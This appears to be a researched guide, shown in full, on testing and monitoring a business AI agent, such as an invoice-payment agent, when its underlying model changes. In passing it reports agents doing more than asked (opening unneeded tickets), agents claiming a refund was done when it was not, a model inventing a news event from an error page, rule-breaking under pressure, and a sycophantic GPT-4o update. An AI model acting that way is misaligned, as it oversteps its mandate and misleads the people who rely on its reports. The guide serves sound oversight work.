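There is less direct evidence about how literally or loosely models read instructions. The clearest example is GPT-4 in June 2023, which ignored the request to think step by step. Toloka attributes 23 to 28 of the 123 cases to a model that found the right rule and then misapplied it. In one case, a shop manager reported that a broken ice machine had injured an employee. The model alerted the right people but then closed the case under the rules for equipment repairs, even though the policy required injury reports to stay open.

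Length affects cost because providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on programming tasks for agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Sol used 12% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on Xu and Wu's knowledge questions but 36% more on the instruction-following prompts, an average of 1,847 instead of 1,357.

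If the invoice agent used as many tokens per invoice as those prompts did, its weekly total would rise from about 540,000 tokens to 740,000. More reasoning doesn't always improve results. On Toloka's tasks, the highest effort setting tested added about 1,100 reasoning tokens per run for both versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol. Terra's success rate rose by 2.5 points, but Sol's barely changed.

Finally, a new model may do more than its owner asked. This was the most common problem in Toloka's review, found in 39 to 43 of the 123 cases. In an airline task, GPT-5.6 updated a customer's contact details correctly and then opened an unnecessary second ticket. The share of runs that left extra records rose from 7% with GPT-5.5 to between 10% and 12%. Toloka says in its summary that unneeded actions and wrong values together make up two-thirds of the cases, but its counts add up to 56% to 60%.

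The accountant's reviewer has a chance to catch a duplicate payment, but not an unwanted email, because nobody reviews those.

### What a model promises and what it does

The accountant would learn very little about a new model by asking the agent whether it will still flag every difference above 2%. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three models that anyone can download (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), giving each the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same invented memories of resisting pressure.

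The researchers first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace scenario in which it had to choose an action, and pushed back on its choice. The scenarios came from 12 regulated fields, and some included an impatient manager or a claim that the rule no longer mattered. The experiment had 5,760 runs, including some without the description and memories. Another AI model scored the answers.

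| Model | Promised to follow the rules | Followed them under pressure | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points |

Switching from Gemma to GLM would more than double the share of broken rules, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Running the same model a second time changed its result by less than a percentage point. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because it was only just statistically significant and Kang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek did not differ measurably.

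The last column, which matters most to someone who writes instructions, shows that the description and memories clearly improved Gemma's behaviour but made no measurable difference to the other two models. If the accountant had spent weeks refining her instructions on one model, much of that work might not carry over to a different model. Kang and colleagues also told the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should stick to its principles, but this had no clear effect.

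These switches were between models from different companies, as happens when an administrator disables one supplier and the platform substitutes another. An update from one version to the next may change an agent's behaviour less. The scenarios were also multiple-choice, which is simpler than handling a real mailbox.

Even providers can miss a change in behaviour when they test a model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

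OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If the invoice agent ran on a more agreeable model, a colleague might persuade it to drop a flag by insisting that the price is correct. Tests that use only invoices would miss this because no one in them disputes a flag.

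### Was it the model?

When an agent starts to behave differently, the evidence that the latest model update caused it is often weaker than it looks. Chishti and colleagues, for example, found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it, but they did so few runs that ordinary variation between answers could also explain the failure.

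In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent tried different styles of answer, GPT-4o judged them, and the agent gradually came to favour the styles that won. Liu measured how strongly habits from one kind of task carried over to another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although both sets used the same named snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024.

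Liu concluded that a silent update to GPT-4o was "the only plausible explanation". The two sets of results don't overlap, so eight runs are enough to show that something changed, but not what changed. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have sent the requests to a different model or returned faulty answers. An exact zero in every run is also suspicious in an experiment with so much randomness. In the same paper, Liu excluded another GPT-4o measurement of zero as a data fault.

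On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through a different service, and the effect returned in all ten runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, either it reversed the change within weeks or the change reached only one of the two services. A fault at the intermediary or in the recording of the results is a simpler explanation. A similar uncertainty applies to employees' agents, because their requests also pass through a platform before reaching the model.

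A user report from July 2026, the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), shows how to investigate such a problem. After the release of GPT-5.6, a developer found that their learning coach, a custom GPT, could no longer use data it had fetched one message earlier. The developer tested this with two messages. The first made the custom GPT fetch a random code from a server, and the second asked it to repeat the code. It answered that the code was missing.

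The developer then repeated the test with eight settings for the recommended model. Only GPT-5.3 Instant passed, and the seven that failed included several older models. As far as the developer remembered, the coach had generally worked with all eight before the release. This points more to a change in ChatGPT itself than to the new model. Another user on the thread said the fault appeared on the web, where the interface had changed, but not in the Android app, which still had the old interface.

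An older thread, *Custom GPT OAuth stuck on “Talking to &lt;domain&gt;”*, describes a similar problem from before GPT-5.6 was widely available. A reply there on OpenAI's behalf described custom GPTs that fetched data, stopped using it after the next turn and sometimes filled in an answer instead. The developer of the learning coach cautioned that the timing did not prove GPT-5.6 was the cause.

If the invoice agent had this fault, it could fetch a purchase order and draft the payment correctly, but invent a price when the accountant asked a follow-up question. If her platform still offered the old model, she could try the developer's approach and run the same few invoices on both models on the same day. If both made the new mistake, she should look first at the platform, the connectors and the supplier spreadsheet. Rewriting her instructions for the new model would probably not help.

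## Testing an agent before it moves to a new model

Running a few invoices through both models can help explain a fault that somebody has already noticed. To find faults before the switch, the accountant needs to run the old and new versions of the agent on a full test set, which is a stored collection of past cases with known right outcomes. Testing only the invoices on which a model has low confidence would not be safe. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared models before and after five updates and found no single signal, such as the model's confidence, that reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

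### Collecting past cases

The best test cases are real invoices that the firm has finished with. The right outcome for each is the payment the firm should have made, which isn't always the draft the reviewer approved, because reviewers miss errors. Invoices a few months old are safer to use, since suppliers have had time to complain about wrong payments.

Each case needs a copy of everything the agent could see at the time: the email, the attachment, the purchase order and the supplier's record. If the agent looks up an old order in today's purchasing system, it may find that the firm has already paid and rightly refuse to draft anything, which the accountant would then count as an error.

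She should also avoid choosing only invoices that the agent handled well, because results vary from run to run and some past successes were lucky. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated 50 tasks. When a repeat differed from the recorded result, it was usually worse if the record was a success and better if the record was a failure. A new model would therefore look worse than it is if it were compared only with the old model's successes. To correct for this, she should run the old version again on the same day as the new one.

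A random sample of 200 recent invoices represents the ordinary work but can miss rare cases. If one in 400 invoices comes from the supplier that splits its bills in two, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none from that supplier. The accountant should add such cases, along with every mistake anyone has caught in live use. She also needs cases in which the agent should not draft a payment, such as a credit note or a reminder about a bill the firm has already paid. About 30 of these extra cases would be a reasonable start. She should score them separately, because they would distort an estimate of everyday accuracy.

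### Writing down what must always hold

Before running anything, the accountant should decide which results would stop the move. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse whatever the new model gets wrong. Chishti and colleagues proposed a scheme for this in April 2026. It has three parts:

- A production contract lists what the model must do, with a measurable threshold for each rule.
- A test suite groups the cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and the owner scores each group separately.
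- A compatibility gate compares each group's score with its threshold. If any group falls short, the update waits for a review.

In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, format all structured data correctly and commit no security violations. A high score on the first rule cannot make up for a failure on another. A contract for the invoice agent could look like this:

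| Group | What must hold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right amount, order, due date and bank account | 93% of the 200 ordinary invoices |
| Flags | The agent flags every difference above 2% | No misses in any case |
| Format | Amounts appear as 1250.00 | Every draft |
| Scope | No payment for a credit note or a reminder | No violations |
| Actions | No email to anyone outside the firm | No violations in any case |

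Format rules are worth testing even though they look trivial. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial equipment, an update is more likely to break the output format than to worsen reasoning, and a broken format is easier to detect automatically.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, code for databases and logins stayed stable across Claude models while structured data changed more, a difference that one overall score could have hidden. But they give no pass rates and did not use a gate to decide on a real update. Stricter thresholds catch more regressions but cause more false alarms. Chishti and colleagues set theirs by intuition and say that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them.

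Meeting a threshold of zero also doesn't show that the agent will never send an outside email. If it sends none in 230 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 1.3% (at 95% confidence), or about five emails a week. Removing the connector's permission to send is much more reliable than testing whether the agent will use it.

### Testing actions without touching live systems

Testing an agent that takes actions can cause real damage. In Copilot Studio, a test runs under a chosen user's identity with the same tools and connectors as in production (Gilboa, 2026, *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available*). If the accountant tested the agent on 200 old invoices under her own login, it could submit 200 duplicate payments for approval.

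The simplest precaution is to make a copy of the agent and replace its payment connector with an action that adds a row to a spreadsheet. The copy gets its own mailbox, and the accountant forwards the old invoices to it. If the payment software has a test environment, IT can connect the copy to that instead. This test also shows whether the software accepts the drafts.

A stand-in system should let the agent make mistakes. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk that pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system might. A separate program records the violation. For the same reason, if the live agent can send email, the test copy should be able to as well, but only to addresses inside the firm. If the accountant disabled sending only in the test copy, she would not find out that the new model emails suppliers.

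Apart from the model and these stand-ins, the copy should match the original. Automatic copying tools don't guarantee this. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a preview feature that moves an agent to a newer harness, the software that runs the model's steps. The feature builds a second agent beside the first but leaves out the knowledge sources. A copy of an invoice agent could therefore lack the supplier spreadsheet, and the accountant might blame the new model for the resulting errors.

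### Comparing the old and new versions

Suppose the old model gets 190 of the 200 ordinary invoices right and the new one gets 188. The total has fallen by only two, but many more individual results have changed.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Old model wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The new model has repaired eight errors and introduced ten regressions. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two versions on the same cases, ignores the 182 cases where both were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 changed cases would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8. Only an even split of 9 to 9 is less uneven, so

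p = 1 − (number of ways to choose 9 from 18) / 2¹⁸ = 1 − 48,620 / 262,144 ≈ 0.81.

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in five, so the test gives no reason to think the new model is worse overall. A split of 14 to 4 would give a p-value of 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.05, while 13 to 5 would give 0.10.

The accountant still has to inspect all ten regressions. McNemar's test compares how many cases improved with how many got worse, so it treats a misspelt reference and a payment to the wrong company as equal. It also does not show whether the regressions share a cause she could fix.

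Some of the 18 changes may come from variation between runs rather than from the new model. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

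The accountant can measure this by running the old version twice. If the second run differs from the first on only four invoices, ordinary variation probably explains few of the 18 changes. If it differs on 16, the comparison reveals very little about the new model. She can then run each of the ten regressions five more times on each model. If the old model gets an invoice right every time and the new one always gets it wrong, the regression is real. If both succeed about three times in five, the agent was already unreliable on that invoice. She should count every run, because repeating a test until it passes and keeping only the passing result would hide the problem.

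### How many cases are enough

The agent's last test found 38 of 40 invoices correct, but with so few cases the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If the accountant tested each version on a different random set of invoices, the number she would need in each set to tell 95% accuracy from 90% is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10))² / 0.05² ≈ 435.

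The 0.925 is the average of the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more cases because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Testing both versions on the same invoices is more efficient, because an invoice that both handle correctly adds no noise to the comparison. If 7% of cases got worse and 2% got better, about 280 shared invoices would be enough to detect the five-point drop. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits Miller (2024) with setting out paired comparisons and sample sizes for language models. It also reports an estimate that detecting a two-point gain on 500 programming tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

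Few employees will collect hundreds of cases for one agent, but a small set is still useful for finding common faults. If a new model mishandles one invoice in ten, a random set of 40 has a 98.5% chance of including at least one that it mishandles. If the fault affects one invoice in a hundred, the chance falls to 33%. A clean result on 40 invoices therefore helps the accountant rule out common faults, but she still needs her added cases to check for the rare ones she already knows about.

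### Inspecting the regressions

The ten regressions are few enough to read one by one, but grouping them by cause makes them easier to repair. Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner recommended a similar approach in 2023, when they studied how changes to models affected software that detects toxic comments. According to *CASPER* (2026), they argued that a single failed case is too noisy to count as a regression in such software, while an overall score is too coarse. They proposed tracking "slices", groups of similar cases on which a model should perform about equally well. The accountant's slices could be scanned invoices, British invoices and bills in two parts.

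Suppose that in five of the ten regressions, the new model failed to flag an invoice more than 2% below the order. In four it misread a British date, and in one it chose the wrong supplier, which had a similar name. When she repeats the runs, the first nine errors recur almost every time on the new model and never on the old one. The wrong supplier appears in one of five runs on each model, so that fault is serious but the new model did not cause it.

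A simple statistic can help to find changes like the missed flags. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define behavioural drift between two versions as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. The owner estimates D as the share of test cases whose outcome type changes. If the new model drafts payments for six invoices that the old one flagged, and flags two that the old one drafted, D is 8/200, or 4%. The total number of flags has fallen by only four, so D picks up changes that a simple count would partly hide.

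Drift can be an improvement, since one of the six missing flags might have been a false alarm. D also leaves out any change within the same type of outcome. Both models drafted a payment for the four British invoices, so the wrong due dates don't raise D. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how much drift is normal. The accountant can get a baseline by calculating D between her two runs of the old version.

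### Accepting, repairing or postponing

The new model's 94% accuracy meets the contract's accuracy rule, but its five missed flags break another rule, so the gate stops the move. For such conflicts, Abbas and colleagues separate failures that a firm can reasonably price, such as staff time spent correcting a due date, from severe ones that it should cap with a fixed limit. The firm then compares costs and benefits only for versions that stay within every limit, so faster processing can never make up for a payment that skipped a required check.

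Both of the new faults look repairable. The accountant can add to the instructions that the 2% rule applies whether the invoice is higher or lower than the order, and that British suppliers write the day first. She should then rerun the whole test set, not only the cases she was trying to fix. It also helps to set aside 50 of the cases before she starts rewording, so that she can check whether the new instructions work on invoices she didn't use to write them.

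If the repair fails, she can keep the agent on the old model for as long as the provider and the platform allow. After that, she can send the affected invoices to a person, or switch the agent off if she cannot tell which ones are affected.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-risk agents at financial institutions. When the underlying model changes version, the institution must suspend the agent at once, discard the old baseline for normal behaviour and restore the agent only after it passes a full set of tests. Agents fall into three tiers by risk, and nobody may waive the rule for the top two. The new baseline needs at least 500 recorded runs for the highest tier and 200 for the next, and people must review at least a tenth of those runs.

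The only evidence for the framework is a simulation of 17 agents that used artificial data and no language model. It tested how a failure spreads between connected agents and how well a monitor detects drift, but not whether suspension prevents harm. Suspending the invoice agent would also leave staff with 400 invoices a week to process by hand. If the old model is still available, keeping it in service during the tests avoids this extra work and is probably just as safe. Suspension makes most sense when the platform has already replaced the model and the agent can act without approval. However, the change must be detected first, and the proposed system relies on checking the provider's API, which may not reveal a switch made by a platform.

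### AI models as graders

A spreadsheet formula can check most of what the invoice agent drafts, so those parts don't need an AI grader. The formula compares amounts, dates and account numbers with the correct values and gives the same result every time. Free text is harder to check because a good explanation of a flag can take many forms. Many testing tools therefore use another AI model to read each answer and pass or fail it.

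Graders can agree closely with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a grader using detailed criteria matched human judgements on 96% of decisions, and its decisions differed between two runs about as often as they differed from the human's. A grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) matched human judgements 88% of the time and was usually too strict when it differed. Other graders are too lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), one grader wrongly passed 2 of 56 failed runs (about 4%), and another wrongly passed about 18%.

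High agreement can mislead when most answers are right. A grader that passed all the accountant's drafts would agree with her on 95% of them and catch no errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues in which graders recognised fewer than a quarter of wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues examined a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They had people read simulated conversations in full and compared what the readers found with the results of an automatic check. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

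The AI grader had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in order confirmations or shopping carts. But its form offered only three categories, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice", and its scores did not affect the final pass or fail. The test might have caught much more if the categories had been better and the scores had counted. An owner who adopts a ready-made grader should check its categories and whether its scores affect the result.

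A grader also can't assess steps it doesn't see. Mohammadi copied correct runs of the simulated refund desk, planted one fault in each of 300 copies, and mixed them with 100 correct runs. A grader that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. When the fault didn't change the reply, the grader flagged faulty runs exactly as often as their correct originals. At those overall rates, a week of 400 invoices with 20 errors would produce about 137 flags, only 12 of them for real errors.

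The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But it missed most of the false promises Mohammadi added to replies. These were small models, and current ones should do better, but no model can detect a skipped check from a reply that looks the same whether or not the check was done.

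Long records are also hard to grade. Graders in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a forbidden file, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions across a long log. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that graders may overlook wrong values passed to a tool, such as a refund of $697 instead of $662.

The grader's model can change too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that grade search results. With one set of grading instructions, an upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused regressions on 6.7% of judgements. If the accountant's platform updated the grader between her two test runs, she could mistake a change in the grading for a change in the agent. Grading both sets of answers on the same day, with the same grader, avoids this.

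Microsoft tests its own graders by damaging good answers in known ways and counting how many the grader catches, as Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* explains. It publishes no error rates, but an owner can repeat the exercise on a small scale. Suppose the accountant takes 40 of the agent's explanations, plants an error in 20, and the grader fails 17 of the damaged ones and one of the intact ones. It catches 85% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it later fails 8% of a new batch, the estimated true error rate is

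(8% − 5%) / (85% − 5%) = 3.75%.

Twenty examples of each kind give only a rough correction, and if the grader catches no errors, no formula can recover the true rate.

### What a non-programmer can do

Copilot Studio has included a testing tool for general use since March 2026. Makers can write test cases in a spreadsheet, each with a question, the expected answer and a method of comparison, such as an exact match or a match in meaning. Microsoft says that makers can run the same set on different models. When they compare two runs, arrows mark each case that changed from pass to fail or fail to pass, according to Microsoft's *Run tests and view results*. McNemar's test uses the counts of these regressions and repairs. Another check shows whether the agent used the expected tool, which can reveal a skipped look-up.

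The tool can also generate questions from the agent's instructions and files. This saves time, but Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* warns that questions generated from existing material are poor at finding gaps in it. For example, they would not cover the supplier that splits its bills, because the accountant never wrote that down. Generated cases and results may also contain sensitive data from the connected account, which every maker with access to the test set can see.

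The guide limits a test set to 100 cases, although Microsoft (2026) planned to support larger sets from September. Results are deleted after 89 days, so the accountant will need to export them to have them at the next model change. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* describes how she can also build graders for her firm's own rules without code. These may help with the contract, but Microsoft cautions that the evaluations measure correctness and performance, not safety.

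The tool suits agents that answer questions better than the invoice agent. Its test cases are typed questions or conversations, and an imported question can have at most 1,000 characters. The accountant could paste in the text of a short invoice to test the matching, but this would not test how the agent reads a crooked scan. To test that, she can forward real invoices to the copy that writes to a spreadsheet instead of the payment system, and use ordinary formulas to compare its rows with the right answers.

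The accountant would need a specialist to connect the copy to a test version of the payment system, or to build a stand-in that records every action. She would also need one for the Copilot Studio Kit, a more advanced set of testing tools. Microsoft's *Analyze test results using Copilot Studio Kit* shows that the kit relies on automated cloud workflows and can draw on separate databases and logs. But once somebody has set up the basic test set, she can schedule it herself. Since April 2026, Microsoft has let makers start evaluations from Power Automate, its no-code automation tool, so the tests could run every Monday even if nobody has announced a new model.

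## Monitoring a running agent for falling quality

The Monday tests use stored invoices and stored supplier records, so the agent will keep passing them after a real supplier changes banks. They also cannot show that colleagues have started to forward credit notes. The accountant has to watch the agent's live work to catch such changes.

### Why uptime and error counts miss silent failures

Software dashboards usually show uptime (the share of time a system is running) and the number of runs that ended in an error. The invoice agent could score perfectly on both while drafting payments to closed accounts, because every run finishes normally. Error counts can even fall as the work gets worse, as they did in Toloka's tests of GPT-5.6.

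The connected systems can hide faults too. When one program asks another for data, the reply includes a status code, and 200 means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines replies that carry this code but contain a wrong number. If the purchasing system returned the price from the wrong order, for example, nothing in the reply would alert the agent to the error. Adding an AI judge without separate evidence helped little: about 70% of answers were still wrong, even when the judge could block them. The paper's own guard uses evidence and withholds an answer when that evidence is bad. At a fault rate of 25%, it answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% without a guard.

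Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes how such failures came to light in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. In eight weeks Wu documented 22 silent failures, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

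The study covers a single system and includes only incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed green, so it was bound to make automated checks look bad. It is better evidence of how long silent failures can last. It also shows that monitoring can fail silently, because 67 of Wu's checks had been running empty commands for months. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each alarm works.

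### Five signals and what they miss

| Signal | Cost for the invoice agent | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of a random sample | An hour a week for 20 invoices, at three minutes each | Errors of any kind, including unexpected ones | Faults that affect only a few invoices |
| Stored cases rerun daily | 100 extra runs a week for 20 cases, about a quarter more than the 400 live runs | Changes in the model or platform | Changes in suppliers, live data or the agent's use |
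| Later facts, such as a disputed payment | Someone's time to record complaints and compare supplier statements | Errors that got past everyone at the firm | Errors nobody complains about |
| Corrections by the reviewer | Very little, if the payment system keeps both versions | Errors the reviewer notices | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Output length, tool use and cost | Very little once someone has set it up | Skipped look-ups and unusually long answers | Wrong values in runs that look normal |

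The random sample is the most informative signal because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. The person who checks it should work out the right payment from the invoice and the order before looking at the draft. But a sample of 20 finds narrow faults slowly. If the agent mishandles one supplier that sends four invoices a week, the first of those invoices takes more than five weeks on average to appear in the sample.

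Counting the reviewer's corrections takes almost no effort, but the count depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If the agent's errors double from 20 to 40 a week while a tiring reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, corrections rise only from 18 to 20, but wrong payments rise from two to 20. The accountant could measure the reviewer's attention by planting a few wrong drafts, as long as she removes any approved ones before the bank pays them.

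Evidence that appears after the agent has acted is harder to dispute, but it comes late and reveals some errors more readily than others. For an agent that pays suppliers, an underpaid supplier will complain within weeks, but an overpaid one may say nothing. Comparing the agent's payments with each supplier's monthly statement would find both kinds of error.

The easiest useful check of tool use is a count. The agent should open at least one purchase order for every invoice, so 400 drafts and 350 look-ups mean that it drafted at least 50 payments without checking the price. Someone must have access to the log to do this. GSA staff were supposed to review robot logs every week but had no access to them.

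The signals are more useful together. If the stored cases still pass but the live sample has got worse, the accountant should suspect the supplier data, the connected systems or a new kind of document. If both have got worse, she should look first at the model and the platform.

Professional teams also rely mainly on people. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 people who answered the survey question about evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because so few people answered. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 75% worked without a test set and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests.

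Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also had people review outputs. In two cases, the judge scored its confidence in each output, experts received the ones with low scores, and the team also checked a random share of the confident ones. The accountant could copy this, but she should calculate her error rate only from the randomly chosen invoices, since the low-scoring ones will contain more errors than usual. Some teams had no quick way to detect mistakes. One that builds agents for insurance work learned about them from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

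### Control charts

If the accountant checks 20 invoices and finds three errors, the agent may have got worse or she may have been unlucky. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps her tell which. She plots the number of errors she finds each week and investigates when it passes a limit that it would rarely pass by chance.

The usual limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average. For n checked invoices and a usual error rate p, it is

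limit = np + 3 × √(np(1 − p)).

With 20 invoices and a usual error rate of 5%, this gives a threshold of 1 + 3 × √0.95 ≈ 3.9, so four errors set off the alarm. If the agent hasn't changed, the chance of four or more errors in a week is 1.6%, or about one false alarm every 63 weeks.

If the error rate doubles to 10%, the chance of finding at least four errors in a week rises only to about 13%, so the alarm takes 1/0.133 ≈ 7.5 weeks on average. The agent makes 20 extra errors in each of those weeks, or about 150 in total. There is also a 12% chance that 15 weeks pass without an alarm.

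| Weekly check | Alarm | False alarms | Average delay if the rate doubles | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 invoices | 4 errors | Once in 63 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 150 |
| 20 invoices | 3 errors | Once in 13 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 62 |
| 20 invoices, with a running score | Score of 3 | Once in about 60 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 114 |
| 100 invoices | 12 errors | Once in 4.5 years | 3.4 weeks | 67 |

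Checking 100 invoices a week would cut the delay by more than half, but it would take five hours instead of one. Lowering the alarm threshold to three errors would shorten the delay about as much with only 20 invoices, but it would cause four false alarms a year. If investigating an alarm means checking another 100 invoices, those false alarms would take 20 hours a year, while checking 100 invoices every week would take more than 200 extra hours. For this agent, the lower threshold is clearly better, provided that people still take the alarm seriously after a few false ones.

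The running score in the third row is a simple version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method. Each week the accountant adds the number of errors found, subtracts 1.5, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Two weeks in a row with three errors each would bring the score from 0 to 3 and set off the alarm, although neither week would do so on the ordinary chart. The score detects a decline sooner because it carries over the excess errors from mildly bad weeks.

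Small declines are the hardest to catch. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the ordinary chart with 20 invoices takes about 14 weeks to detect the change. By then the agent has made about 170 extra errors, more than it would have made if the rate had doubled before the chart detected it.

The chart can also show a problem with the checking. At a 5% error rate, a week with no errors in the sample is common, but five such weeks in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. A run that long may mean that the agent has improved or that the person checking has stopped looking closely.

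*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. It's easy to set the alarm limit wrongly. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that compares an agent's 100 most recent runs with a baseline of 500. When they set the limit by comparing one half of the baseline with the other, the monitor flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier. The limit was far too tight because averages of 100 runs vary more than averages of 250. They fixed this by calculating the limit for the sample sizes the monitor used. The accountant would make a similar mistake if she applied the three-sigma limit for 100 invoices, about 11.5%, to samples of 20. Three errors would then set off the alarm, and she would get far more false alarms than she had planned for.

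The usual rate can also become outdated. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that fixed baselines become useless when agents work together, because the agents naturally drift as they interact. A single invoice agent is simpler, so the 5% from its first weeks is a reasonable baseline until the accountant changes its instructions or accepts a new model.

### A forerunner from software robots

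In *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, Průcha (2023) studied 12 processes run by software robots, mostly at banks. Processes whose time per case varied more tended to have a smaller share of cases processed successfully, with a correlation of −0.91 for the best measure of variation. Individual cases that took unusually long or short times did not predict the success rate.

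Twelve processes is a small sample, and two of the robots succeeded on only 5% and 19% of their cases, but the correlation is still about −0.8 without those two. A bigger limitation is that Průcha compared robots with each other and did not follow any one robot over time. Despite its title, the paper therefore contains no control chart and doesn't show how quickly someone would notice a decline.

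Timing is an attractive signal because every platform can record it without anyone reading an invoice. But it varies for harmless reasons, such as a long invoice or a busy server. It also reveals little about an agent that swaps the day and month in 03/04/2026, since the wrong reading takes as long as the right one.

### Finding silent failures in logs

An agent's log records each step it took, including the tools it called and what they returned. If software could find silent failures in these logs, nobody would have to check samples by hand. Researchers published many attempts to do this in 2025 and 2026. One difficulty is that the same agent may take different steps for the same request, so an unusual log can still come from a correct run (*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, 2025).

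Silent failures are common enough to justify monitoring. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 recorded runs, or about one in six, although the runs involved security-related programming tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied one kind of silent failure, in which the agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

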